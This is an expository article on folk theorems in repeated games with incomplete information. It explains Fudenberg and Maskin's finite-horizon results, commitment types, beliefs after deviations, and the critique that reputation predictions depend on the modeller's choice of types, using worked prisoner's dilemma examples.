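# Folk theorems with incomplete information and the choice of commitment types

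## What are repeated games, types and reputations?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly, usually knowing what everyone has done so far. Economists use such games to study cartels, lending, product quality and other relationships in which how a player acts today affects how others treat that player later. When the game has no known end and the players are patient, almost any pattern of behaviour can arise in equilibrium. Economists call this result the folk theorem because its origins are unclear. When everyone knows which round is the last, there can be only one pattern of behaviour that arises in equilibrium.

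Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that a small doubt about whether the opponent is an ordinary payoff-maximiser can restore nearly all of those possibilities, even when the game has a fixed end. Their theorem lets the modeller choose what the unusual opponent would do, so critics have objected that such models predict only what the modeller assumes.

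### One game, played once

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2016) uses the payoffs below. Player 1 chooses the row and receives the first number in each cell.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **D** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

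A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So (D,D) is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players would be better off at (C,C). When the players repeat this game, the one-shot version is called the stage game.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. If player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1's best response is to defect, which gives an expected payoff of 6q + (1 − q) = 1 + 5q. This is lowest when q is zero, so player 1's minmax payoff is 1, and by symmetry so is player 2's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest punishment is also the equilibrium action. In many other games, punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, which causes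 much of the theory's difficulty.

Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them by mixing the four cells, for instance by switching between cells over time. The individually rational payoffs are the feasible ones that give every player more than the minmax payoff. Here they fill a four-sided region with corners at (1,1), (1,5.8), (5,5) and (5.8,1), excluding the two edges on which a player gets exactly 1. Some payoffs in the region are lopsided. If the players alternate between (C,C) and (D,C), player 1 averages 5.5 and player 2 averages 2.5, which is still above 1 even though player 2 gets nothing every other round.

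### A known last period

Now suppose the two players meet exactly 20 times and each cares about their own total payoff. Steady cooperation would give each of them 100, and steady defection 20. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) gives the standard argument for why each ends up with only 20. In round 20 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect, whatever has happened before. In round 19 both foresee this and know that nothing they do now will change round 20, so round 19 is in effect a one-shot game too, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 18, and so on back to round 1.

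This reasoning, called backward induction, identifies the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, adds that the players defect in all 20 rounds in every Nash equilibrium, not only the subgame-perfect one. A player whose strategy led to cooperating in the last round would do better by playing D there, since no punishment can follow. Once the last round is settled, the same argument rules out cooperation in each earlier round in turn.

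Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox of 1978 drew attention to how odd such conclusions are. Backward induction implies that a chain with branches in 20 towns never fights a local competitor, even though it would seem to have good reason to fight the first one to frighten off the other 19.

The argument holds only if the stage game has a single equilibrium payoff. If there are several, the players can use the choice among them as a reward or punishment near the end. Each player must also be sure what kind of opponent they face because, as Rasmusen points out, always defecting is not a dominant strategy in the repeated game. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on, a player who defects from the start collects 6 + 19 = 25, while one who cooperates for 19 rounds and defects in the last collects 95 + 6 = 101. Backward induction excludes the second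 plan only because both players know that no such opponent exists.

### No last period

Backward induction can't start without a last round. The game need not go on forever, however. Rasmusen notes that the logic of the infinite game still holds if the game has a constant chance of ending after each round, since the future looks the same from every round. It no longer holds if the game must end by some fixed date, even if the exact end is uncertain, because the remaining time runs out.

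Economists usually assume that players discount the future, so that a payoff one round later counts for δ times as much, with δ between 0 and 1. They then multiply the discounted sum by (1 − δ), so that 5 in every round averages to 5. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and defect forever afterwards. Conforming gives an average of 5. Defecting gives 6 once and 1 in every later round, which averages to 6(1 − δ) + δ = 6 − 5δ. The threat of permanent defection therefore sustains cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/5. The same threat sustains the lopsided arrangement with averages near 5.5 and 2.5 only if δ is at least about 0.56, because player 2 is most tempted to defect in the rounds of mutual cooperation, just before a round that gives them 0.

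The classical folk theorem generalises this. As Fudenberg and Maskin state it, any individually rational payoffs are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players discount the future little enough. The proof starts with actions that give each player i the desired payoff vᵢ. Everyone plays these actions until some player i deviates, after which the others hold i to the minmax payoff mᵢ forever. If bᵢ is the most that player i can get in one round, deviating is worth at most (1 − δ)bᵢ + δmᵢ. As δ approaches 1, this falls towards mᵢ, which is less than vᵢ by assumption.

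A threat to hold a player to the minmax payoff forever is not credible if carrying it out would hurt the punishers more than it benefits them. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat, in which the players respond to any deviation by returning permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. No player has a reason to abandon that punishment, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. However, it supports only payoffs that are better for every player than those of the chosen stage-game equilibrium. This restriction excludes no additional payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium and minmax payoffs are both 1, but it excludes many in other games.

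Fudenberg and Maskin closed the gap for two players with a harsh but short punishment. After a deviation, each player minmaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original path. If either player stops punishing early, the punishment restarts, which only delays the return to better payoffs. Three or more players may be unable to all minmax each other at once, so those who carry out a punishment must be rewarded afterwards. The game therefore has to allow rewards for them without an equal reward for the player they punished. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a game that doesn't allow this, three players each pick one of two options, and all of them receive 1 if the picks match and 0 otherwise. Each player's minmax payoff is 0, but every perfect equilibrium gives them an average payoff of at least 1/4, however patient they are.

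That exception is degenerate. For most games, the folk theorem allows such a wide range of behaviour that Rasmusen considers it meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. The modeller has to defend the chosen equilibrium on other grounds.

### Types and priors

So far, the players have known each other's payoffs. If they don't, player 1's choice depends on what player 1 thinks player 2's payoffs are, on what player 1 thinks player 2 thinks about player 1's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided writing out this regress by supposing that a lottery assigns each player a type before play begins. A player's type includes everything private about them, including their payoffs and their beliefs about others. All the players know the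 odds of the lottery, which are called the prior, but each sees only their own type.

In models of reputation, the prior usually puts most of its weight on a normal type, who has the payoffs of the original game and chooses freely. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, divide types into payoff types, who maximise a payoff and include the normal type, and commitment types, who have no payoffs and carry out a fixed plan. Older papers call commitment types "crazy" or "irrational". A commitment type might cooperate in every round, or its plan might depend on history, as in tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

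The line between the two groups is blurred. Harsanyi observed that, for the purposes of the theory, a strategy a player cannot use is equivalent to one whose payoff is so bad that the player would never want to use it. A player committed to C can therefore be a payoff type who gets 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, whatever the opponent does. Tit-for-tat is harder to treat this way. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that a payoff for the whole repeated game can reward following tit-for-tat, but that no direct change to the stage-game payoffs will produce such a payoff. Those changes yield a player who always cooperates or one who always defects, and neither affects normal players in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to both is to defect.

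### Beliefs, and what to believe after the impossible

As the game goes on, players learn about each other's types from what they see. Suppose player 2 gives player 1 a 0.9 chance of being normal and a 0.1 chance of being a commitment type who cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Suppose also that a normal player 1 would cooperate in the first round half the time. Player 1 cooperates. By Bayes' rule the probability of the commitment type rises to

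0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18.

If the normal type keeps choosing by coin toss and player 2 also cooperates, five consecutive rounds of cooperation raise the probability to about 0.78. A single unprovoked defection lowers it to zero. The inference depends on what player 2 expects of the normal type. If player 2 expects the normal type to cooperate for certain, seeing C leaves the probability at 0.1.

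If both types are certain to cooperate in the first round, Bayes' rule can't determine what player 2 should believe after a defection, because the numerator and denominator are both zero. Yet player 2 would still have to choose what to do next, and player 1's decision not to defect depends on that choice. Player 2's beliefs after events that never happen in equilibrium therefore help determine how player 1 behaves in equilibrium.

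The usual solution concept for such games is sequential equilibrium, introduced by Kreps and Wilson (1982) in *Sequential Equilibria*. It consists of strategies together with beliefs at every point where a player might have to move. Each choice must be optimal for the rest of the game given those beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Where the rule does not apply, beliefs must be the limit of those that would arise if every player took every available action by mistake with some small probability, as Kreps and Ramey (1987) describe the condition in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*.

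This still allows different beliefs after a surprising defection. If the normal type slips far more often than the commitment type, players should conclude that the defector is probably normal. If the commitment type slips more often, they should shift their beliefs toward that type instead, and if both slip equally often, the probabilities don't change. The defection must come from the normal type only if the rules give the commitment type no option to defect. In their finite-horizon proof, Fudenberg and Maskin stipulate that everyone believes a deviator is normal. Weinstein and Yildiz impose the same restriction when they define the tit-for-tat player by its payoffs instead of by a limit on its moves.

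*Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives an example in which the outcome depends on the stipulated belief. A firm considering whether to enter a market is equally likely to be weak or strong. The incumbent gets 50 from sharing the market, 60 from fighting a weak entrant and 0 from fighting a strong one. In one equilibrium, both types enter and the incumbent shares, because a fight is worth only 30 on average. In another, both types stay out because the incumbent would fight. Fighting is optimal if the incumbent believes an entrant has only a 0.1 chance of being strong, because a fight is then worth 54 on average. Since no firm enters, nothing contradicts this belief. The second equilibrium satisfies the formal requirements, but Rasmusen calls it implausible because the belief requires weak firms to enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones.

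### Two meanings of "reputation"

Economists use the word "reputation" for two things. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, one can describe players who cooperate under the threat of permanent defection as maintaining a reputation for cooperating, which the first defection would destroy. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach and remark that it adds nothing to the formal analysis. The players already know everything about each other. After 50 rounds of cooperation, the remaining game is identical to the one they began with, and the only theoretical reason to expect cooperation in round 51 is that this equilibrium prescribes it. Another equilibrium, in which both players defect forever, is equally consistent with the payoffs.

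In the other sense, a reputation is what the other players believe about one's type. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, proposes keeping the word "reputation" for this sense and using "trust" for the first, because others trust a player to do something, whereas a reputation concerns what they believe the player to be. Past actions matter here because they are evidence of the player's type. A normal player may cooperate, despite the immediate temptation not to, to avoid revealing that they are normal. The reputation need not grow to have this effect. In the example above, if the normal type always imitates the commitment type, player 2 learns nothing and the probability stays at 0.1, but player 1 still has a reason to keep imitating, since deviating would reduce the probability to zero.

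Reputation in this second sense can affect play even when players know which period is the last. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player is enough to make normal players cooperate through most of a long but finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

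## What did Fudenberg and Maskin prove, and how?

The 1982 result on tit-for-tat takes one unusual opponent as given and shows how normal players behave when they might be facing it. Fudenberg and Maskin instead started from the payoffs that normal players were to receive, then designed an unusual opponent who would make those payoffs an equilibrium. They call the normal type "sane" and the commitment type "crazy". Their results for finite games are Theorems 3 and 4 of the 1986 paper.

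### What the theorems state

In both theorems, the players repeat a stage game a known number of times and add up their payoffs without discounting. Theorem 3 holds for any number of players. Its parts come in this order:

1. Choose any Nash equilibrium of the stage game.
2. Choose any feasible target payoffs that give every player more than that equilibrium does.
3. Choose any positive number ε, however small.
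4. There is then a minimum length such that, for every greater number of rounds,
5. there is a game of incomplete information in which each player is normal with probability 1 − ε, and
6. that game has a sequential equilibrium in which every player's average payoff is within ε of the target.

Theorem 4 covers only two players, but it drops the requirement that the target payoffs exceed those of a stage-game equilibrium. Any individually rational payoffs can be the target, including payoffs worse for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

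The commitment type enters at step 5, after the target, so the modeller can use a different type for each target, and even for each ε and each length. Fudenberg and Maskin note this in a remark on Theorem 3, which, they write, "asserts the existence of a game as well as of an equilibrium". Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, describes the method as picking one very specific type of craziness for each payoff vector. Neither theorem shows that nearly every payoff is possible with a single fixed set of types.

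The number ε is both the probability that a player is not normal and the permitted distance between the average payoff and the target. A smaller ε tightens both requirements, so the game has to be longer to meet them.

### Targets above the Nash payoff

The proof of Theorem 3 adapts Friedman's threat, a permanent return to a stage-game equilibrium, to a game with a known last round. The commitment type plays its part in the target as long as everyone has done so. Once anyone deviates, it plays its part in the chosen Nash equilibrium until the game ends. Everyone believes that a deviator is normal.

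After a deviation, both types play the Nash equilibrium in every remaining round. No player can gain by doing anything else, because the opponents will play it whatever that player does. Beliefs about the deviator's type don't matter, since the two types behave alike.

Now consider a normal player in a two-player game with T rounds left and no deviation so far. Let v be the player's target payoff, y the Nash payoff, b the highest payoff the player can get in any one round and w the lowest. A player who deviates gets at most b now and y in every later round, which adds up to

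b + (T − 1)y.

The alternative is to play the target until the opponent deviates, and the Nash action after that. The opponent is a commitment type with probability at least ε, since a commitment type never deviates first and a clean record therefore can't count against it. Against that type the player collects v in all T rounds. Against a normal opponent the worst case is an immediate deviation, which leaves the player with w in this round and y afterwards. Conforming therefore gives at least

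εTv + (1 − ε)(w + (T − 1)y).

A player who conforms against a normal opponent loses at most about b − w, however long the game is. Against a commitment type, conforming can gain the player v − y in every round, so the total gain grows with T. With enough rounds left, conforming is the better choice even if ε is very small.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the target (5,5) means cooperating in every round. The commitment type cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Deviating gives at most 6 + (T − 1), and conforming gives at least 5εT + (1 − ε)(T − 1). Conforming is better when

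4εT + ε > 6.

If ε is 0.01, this holds whenever 150 or more rounds remain.

Suppose the modeller wants (3,3) instead. The players can reach it with public randomisation. They all see the same coin toss before each round and play (C,C) on heads and (D,D) on tails. The new commitment type plays this way until someone deviates, then defects for good. A round on the target is now worth only 2 more than a round of mutual defection, down from 4. The condition becomes 2εT + ε > 6, so normal players play according to the coin toss while about 300 or more rounds remain.

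In the prisoner's dilemma, this argument proves more than Theorem 3 states. After a deviation, the commitment type defects whatever anyone does, so by backward induction normal players must defect too. Before a deviation, the comparison holds whatever a normal opponent is planning. The following results therefore hold in *every* sequential equilibrium. If the commitment type cooperates until the first defection, normal players cooperate until fewer than 150 rounds remain. If the commitment type follows the coin, normal players follow it until about the last 300 rounds. In a very long game, the behavior of a type with probability 0.01 determines whether normal players average nearly 5 or nearly 3.

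The proof can leave play in the last 149 rounds of the game with target (5,5) unspecified, because a normal player can secure a payoff of 1 in each of those rounds by defecting. Those rounds therefore lower the player's total payoff by at most 4 × 149 = 596 relative to the target. In a game of 6,000 rounds, this keeps the average within 0.1 of 5. Bringing it within 0.01, as the theorem guarantees for ε = 0.01, takes about 60,000 rounds.

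### How unlikely, and how long

For two players and a small ε, the number of rounds that must remain is roughly (b − w) / (ε(v − y)). A commitment type that is ten times less likely requires ten times as many rounds:

| Probability of the commitment type | Rounds needed for (5,5) | Rounds needed for (3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

The required length also rises as the target approaches the Nash payoff. A target of (1.1, 1.1) requires about 6,000 rounds at ε = 0.01, because a player who conforms gains only 0.1 per round over mutual defection. When the target payoffs are unequal, the required length depends on the player who gets less. For (5.5, 2.5), about 400 rounds must remain for player 2 to be sure to conform.

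The number of rounds grows much faster with more players, because the bound uses only the case in which all the other players are commitment types. With n players, that case has probability ε to the power n − 1. For three players with payoffs in the same range and a target of 5 each, 150 rounds become 15,000.

These lengths suffice but may be longer than necessary. The bound assumes that a normal opponent deviates immediately, although normal opponents also conform in equilibrium. Cooperation may therefore last longer than the bound guarantees.

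### Targets below the Nash payoff

The threat in Theorem 3 fails if the target gives the players less than the stage-game equilibrium does, because returning to the equilibrium would then reward the deviator. Adding a third action, P for "punish", to the prisoner's dilemma shows how Theorem 4 handles such targets. Whoever plays P gets −1, and an opponent who plays C or D against it gets 0.

| | C | D | P |
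|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, −1 |
| **D** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **P** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player always does worse by playing P than by playing D, so (D,D) is still the only Nash equilibrium. But a player whose opponent plays P can get at most 0, so the minmax payoff falls from 1 to 0 and payoffs of (0.5, 0.5) become individually rational. The players can reach these payoffs with a public draw that selects (D,D) with probability 3/4 and (P,P) with probability 1/4. This target is a demanding test of the theorem because both players would be better off defecting in every round.

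A punisher who plays P suffers more than the victim and would rather not play it. In an infinite game without discounting, players can respond to a refusal to punish with a longer punishment, respond to a refusal to carry out that punishment with an even longer one, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that this escalation can fail both with discounting and in finite games, because the severity of punishments is limited. They therefore reuse the short mutual punishment from their theorem on infinitely repeated two-player games.

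On its own, this scheme fails by backward induction in a finite game between two players who know each other to be normal, because neither would play P in the last round. Fudenberg and Maskin keep the scheme for most of the game and use the commitment types to support play at the end. They divide the game into a main phase (Phase I), a short transition (Phase II) and an endgame (Phase III). The table shows the plan for the example with ε = 0.01.

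| Phase | Rounds | Play if nobody deviates | Response to a deviation | Belief about the deviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main phase | All but the last 8,413 | Target | Both play P for 12 rounds, starting again after any further deviation | Unchanged: committed with probability 0.01 |
| Transition | The next 12 | Target, or the rest of a punishment that began earlier | None until the endgame | Certainly committed |
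| Endgame | The last 8,401 | (D,D) | None to new deviations; a committed player punishes one from the transition | Unchanged |

Normal and committed players behave identically in the main phase and the transition, unless they have already deviated in the transition. They behave differently in the endgame, but only if someone deviated during the transition. The players' incentives to follow the plan are easiest to check by working backwards from the end.

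In the endgame, both types play D in every round if nobody deviated in the transition. This requires no threat, since D is the best reply to D. If one player deviated, a normal opponent still plays D, but a committed opponent plays P until the game ends. Against a committed opponent, the deviator gets at most 0 per round instead of 1. The deviator learns the opponent's type from the first move of the endgame.

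**The transition.** Deviating can improve a player's payoff by at most 6 − (−1) = 7 in a round, or 84 over all 12 rounds. In exchange, the player takes a 0.01 chance of losing 1 in every round of the endgame. If the endgame has α rounds, the expected loss is 0.01α, which exceeds 84 once α is greater than 8,400. In general, with the minmax payoffs set to 0 and a punishment of β rounds, the condition is

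α > β(b − w) / (εy),

using whichever player's payoffs require the longer endgame.

In the main phase, a player who stays on the target for 13 rounds expects 13 × 0.5 = 6.5, while a player who deviates gets at most 6 immediately and then −1 in each of the next 12 rounds, for a total of at most −6.

Players also have a reason to carry out the punishment. A player who obeys from the start gets −1 for 12 rounds and then returns to the target, for a total of −11.5 over 13 rounds. A player who refuses only in the first round gets 0 in that round, but the 12 rounds of punishment then start again, for a total of −12. A player who refuses later loses more, because they have to repeat rounds they have already completed. The transition is exactly as long as one punishment, so the punishment ends before the endgame begins even if a player deviates in the last round of the main phase.

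Fudenberg and Maskin make the punishment at least b/v rounds long, which is 6/0.5 = 12 rounds in this example. Four rounds would be enough here, because a deviator would get at most 6 − 4 = 2 over five rounds, while a player who conforms gets 2.5. That would shorten the endgame from 8,400 rounds to just over 2,800.

If everyone follows the 12-round plan, the players average 0.5 until the endgame and 1 during it. The endgame raises the overall average above the target of 0.5, and the game must last about 420,000 rounds to bring it within 0.01 of that target. Neither α nor β depends on the total length of the game, so the modeller can make the main phase as large a share of the game as they like by lengthening it.

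### Why the end does not unravel

When players know each other to be normal, backward induction works because the endgame goes the same way whatever they did before. With commitment types, the endgame can go in two ways. A player who conformed during the transition gets 1 per round, while one who deviated expects at most 0.99, because one opponent in a hundred will punish. The difference is tiny in each round, but over the endgame it adds up to more than the gain from deviating.

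Benoît and Krishna (1998) treat this result as one case of a general one in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*. They divide any repeated game into a finite stretch of play and an endgame. If each player's payoff differs enough between equilibria of the endgame, the players can use the worse equilibrium as a threat, and a folk theorem follows for the stretch before it. A stage game in which every player has two different equilibrium payoffs provides this threat by itself. The prisoner's dilemma does not, but a small chance of meeting a commitment type provides it.

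Fudenberg and Maskin's published proof of Theorem 4 assumes that some stage-game equilibrium gives both players strictly more than their minmax payoffs, a restriction the theorem itself does not have. If y were 0 in the formula for α, no endgame would be long enough, since a player would lose nothing by being held to the minmax payoff instead of the Nash payoff. They refer to their 1985 working paper for a more complex argument that covers the remaining cases. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma, without P, fails the assumption because its Nash and minmax payoffs are both 1, but Theorem 3 already covers every individually rational target in that game.

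### What players must believe about a deviator

Theorem 4 depends heavily on beliefs after events that never happen in equilibrium. If player 2 deviates in the transition, player 1 must then be certain that player 2 is committed. This certainty keeps player 1 from deviating too, because a committed player 2 would respond with P throughout the endgame.

The published plan seems to contain a slip. It has the commitment type play its Nash action, D in the example, if both players deviated in the transition. Player 1 could then deviate after player 2 without being punished, although the proof treats that deviation as unprofitable. The plan can be fixed by having the commitment type punish in this case too, and the endgame does not need to be longer.

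Fudenberg and Maskin emphasise that they did not choose the beliefs arbitrarily. They write that the theorem is false if players respond to a deviation by becoming certain that the deviator is sane. They attach this comment to Theorem 3, but the proof of Theorem 3 uses that belief, so they must mean Theorem 4.

The example suggests why the belief matters. If deviating proved that a player was normal, two players who had both deviated would know that they faced a normal opponent. By backward induction, they would then play (D,D) for the rest of the game and each get 1 per round, twice the target, so players could gain by deviating. This problem doesn't arise in Theorem 3, where the target is better than the Nash payoff and players have nothing to gain by proving that they are normal.

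The required belief also restricts the choice of commitment type. In Theorem 4, the commitment type must be able to deviate from its plan, even though its payoffs make it prefer not to. If it couldn't, any player who deviated would have to be normal.

### Kreps's objection

David Kreps raised a more basic doubt about the belief. Commitment types prefer to follow their plan, so one would expect a player who departs from it to be normal. In the equilibrium in Theorem 4, players instead believe that such a player is a commitment type.

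Kreps put the objection in terms of strategic stability, a standard that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had proposed. A sequential equilibrium needs only one pattern of small mistakes that would produce its beliefs. Stability is much stricter, because the prediction must hold under every pattern of sufficiently small mistakes. In some patterns, normal players slip more often than committed ones, so a deviation would not make the opponent more confident that the deviator is committed. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore accept that their equilibrium may not be stable. *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987) develops several formal restrictions on beliefs after unexpected messages, shows that they can eliminate many unintuitive equilibria, and relates them to stability.

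In response, Fudenberg and Maskin changed the commitment type. In each round of the transition, it now follows its plan with probability 1 − μ and plays every other action with some small positive probability. Normal players never deviate in equilibrium. If player 2 makes some particular wrong move with probability 0.001 when committed and never when normal, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a player who makes it is committed as

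(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0) = 1.

The belief that the original proof had to stipulate now follows from the prior and the players' strategies. If μ is small enough, expected payoffs hardly change, and the same strategies remain an equilibrium.

The repair works against Kreps's test because μ stays fixed while the probability of mistakes in the test goes to zero. It is less convincing if normal players' mistake rate does not go to zero. If the prior probability that a player is committed is 0.01, committed players must make a deviating move about 9,800 times as often as normal players for that move to leave an opponent 99% sure that the deviator is committed. The modeller has to build this difference into the commitment type along with its punishments.

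Fudenberg and Maskin state that the modified game has no events of probability zero. But they introduce the random moves only in the transition, so a deviation in the main phase still has probability zero for both types. The players must still leave their beliefs unchanged after such a deviation. Letting the commitment type make occasional random moves in the main phase too would probably fix this. A deviator would then appear committed, which brings no advantage under the plan, and the opponent would have even more reason to behave well in the transition.

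### Three or more players

Theorem 3 holds for any number of players because they can all return to the same Nash equilibrium at once. The punishments in Theorem 4 are harder to extend beyond two players, because three players may be unable to minmax each other simultaneously, and the punishers then need a reward for punishing.

In their theorem for infinite games with three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin provide the reward after the punishment ends. The players move to a new path on which everyone except the original deviator gets a small bonus. Such a path exists if the set of individually rational payoffs has full dimension, meaning as many dimensions as there are players, because some players' payoffs can then be raised slightly without raising the others'. Fudenberg and Maskin note that the same assumption would let them extend Theorem 4 to three or more players, but the 1986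 paper does not include a proof.

Their three-player matching game lacks full dimension because all three players always get the same payoff as each other, so the possible payoffs lie on a line.

*Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1992) later replaced full dimension with a weaker condition, non-equivalent utilities (NEU), which requires only that no two players have the same interests. Two players have the same interests if one's payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's plus a constant.

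Benoît and Krishna avoid both conditions by using Quan Wen's effective minmax payoff as the lower bound on payoffs. It takes into account that any player with the same interests as the victim can also respond to the punishment. In the matching game, the ordinary minmax payoff is 0 because two players can choose different options and leave the third no way to match both. But one of those two could then switch and create a match, which would benefit all three. The group can best keep payoffs down by having everyone toss a coin, since nobody can then get more than 1/4 by switching. The effective minmax payoff is therefore 1/4, equal to the lowest average that Fudenberg and Maskin found in their example.

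The 1986 proofs also assume at first that players can observe the probabilities with which others choose their actions. This matters when the harshest punishment is a random mixture, because a punisher might favour the action in the mixture that gives them the highest payoff, and no one could tell from a single move. Fudenberg and Maskin argue that their results still hold if players see only the actions. For infinite games with three or more players, they adjust the payoffs after a punishment to cancel any advantage from having used a higher-payoff action, so the punisher is willing to randomise as the plan requires. The example with P does not need this correction, because P is a single action and everyone can see whether a player has chosen it.

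### One type for every target

Fudenberg and Maskin tailor the commitment type to the target, but Benoît and Krishna show that this is unnecessary. They introduce a player who, with probability ε, is indifferent among all outcomes. Any action is optimal for this payoff type, so it is willing to reward, punish or do nothing, as the equilibrium requires.

Their construction uses this type only near the end of the game. For example, take a block of about 600 rounds of the dilemma with P, in which each player is indifferent with probability 0.01. In one equilibrium, everyone plays D throughout. In another, the players choose (C,C) in the first round and D after that. If someone defects in the first round, an indifferent opponent plays P for the rest of the block, and this small risk is enough to deter the defection. Each player's payoff differs by 4 between the two equilibria. A sequence of such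 blocks, with types drawn independently in each, makes the difference as large as the modeller needs.

The players can then use the better sequence as a reward and the worse one as a punishment. This lets them target any feasible payoffs above the effective minmax in the earlier part of the game, without any irrationality in that part. Because the unusual behaviour appears only towards the end, Benoît and Krishna suggest that "senility" describes it better than irrationality. The same indifferent type supports every target, and only the equilibrium changes.

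## Do reputation models predict only what their types build in?

The introduction to the 1986 paper already contains the main objection to reputation models. Models with a known last round had seemed to improve on infinitely repeated games because each of them had far fewer equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin warned that these equilibria depend on the exact form of irrationality that the modeller specifies, which is why they could obtain nearly every payoff by varying it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, calls the problem prior-dependence. Written out, the objection runs:

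1. The prediction changes with the types that the model allows.
2. The assumption that players are rational does not determine which types to allow.
3. The types need only tiny probabilities, which nobody can measure well enough to settle the choice.
4. The prediction therefore reflects the modeller's choice of types.

### How a small chance of tit-for-tat produces cooperation

One can test the first premise by changing the type, starting with tit-for-tat, while keeping the dilemma and the prior the same. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) gave player 1 a small chance ε of being able to play only tit-for-tat, while player 2 was certain to be normal. Their proof covers general payoffs. With the payoffs used here and ε = 0.01, it goes as follows.

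Once it is common knowledge that player 1 is normal (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), backward induction applies and each player gets 1 in every remaining round. Player 1 reveals that they are normal by doing anything tit-for-tat would not do. So if player 2 defects, player 1 defects in the next round, whether normal or not. Tit-for-tat requires it, and a normal player who cooperated would lose a point in that round and reveal their type.

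Player 2 can profit from the chance of meeting tit-for-tat by cooperating until player 1 defects and then defecting until the end. If player 1 is normal, player 2 loses at most 1 point compared with mutual defection, by getting 0 instead of 1 in a single round. If player 1 plays tit-for-tat, player 2 earns 4 extra points in every round. With n rounds left, player 2 can therefore expect at least 4εn − 1 points more than mutual defection would give. If player 2 has just defected, it must first cooperate for a round against a defector, and this lower bound falls to 4ε(n − 1) − 2.

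A normal player 1 can share in this gain by imitating tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 6 points behind the opponent, because they fall behind only when the opponent defects against their cooperation, and they catch up before cooperating again. So player 1 can count on at least 4ε(n − 1) − 8.

Now suppose player 2 has just cooperated and n rounds remain. By defecting, player 1 gets at most 5 points more than mutual defection in this round and nothing extra afterwards. By cooperating, player 1 loses at most 1 point in this round and can expect at least 4ε(n − 2) − 8 from the rest. Cooperating is better if

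4ε(n − 2) − 9 > 5,

which holds at ε = 0.01 whenever more than 352 rounds remain.

Until then, player 1 behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, and player 2 learns nothing about player 1's type. Each defection during this time lowers player 2's total by at least 4 points, which limits how many player 2 will make. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. In this example, the limit is about 1,100 rounds, a small part of a game of 100,000. They point out that their limits are loose. If player 2 were certain of facing tit-for-tat, player 2 would defect only in the last round, but the same formula would allow defections in the last five.

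### The same dilemma with other types

Only the committed player's plan varies in the table. The payoffs and the 0.01 chance that player 1 is committed stay the same throughout. The results hold in every sequential equilibrium and describe what happens when player 1 is normal.

| Plan of the committed player 1 | What normal players do | Average payoffs in a very long game |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect in every round | 1, 1 |
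| Always defect | Defect in every round | 1, 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate in all but about 1,100 rounds, at most | Near 5, 5 |
| Cooperate until someone defects, then always defect | Cooperate until about 150 rounds remain | Near 5, 5 |
| Follow a public coin between (C,C) and (D,D) until someone deviates, then always defect | Follow the coin until about 300 rounds remain | Near 3, 3 |
| Alternate between C and D as long as player 2 always cooperates, then always defect | Player 1 alternates and player 2 cooperates until about 400 rounds remain | Near 5.5, 2.5 |

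The last three rows use the comparison from the proof of Theorem 3. The comparison works even though only player 1 can be committed. Player 2 keeps to the target because player 1 might be committed, and a normal player 1 keeps to it so that player 2 will continue.

The first premise is therefore true of this game, although some changes of type make no difference. A player who always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player and one who punishes forever all behave identically towards someone who cooperates, and differ only in how they treat a defector. Nobody gains from being mistaken for a player who cooperates even with defectors. Wolitzky gives a similar example from the chain-store game, where a small chance that the chain always accommodates its competitors changes nothing. No type can hold a normal player's average payoff below the minmax payoff, so the modeller can't choose types that produce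 payoffs outside the individually rational set.

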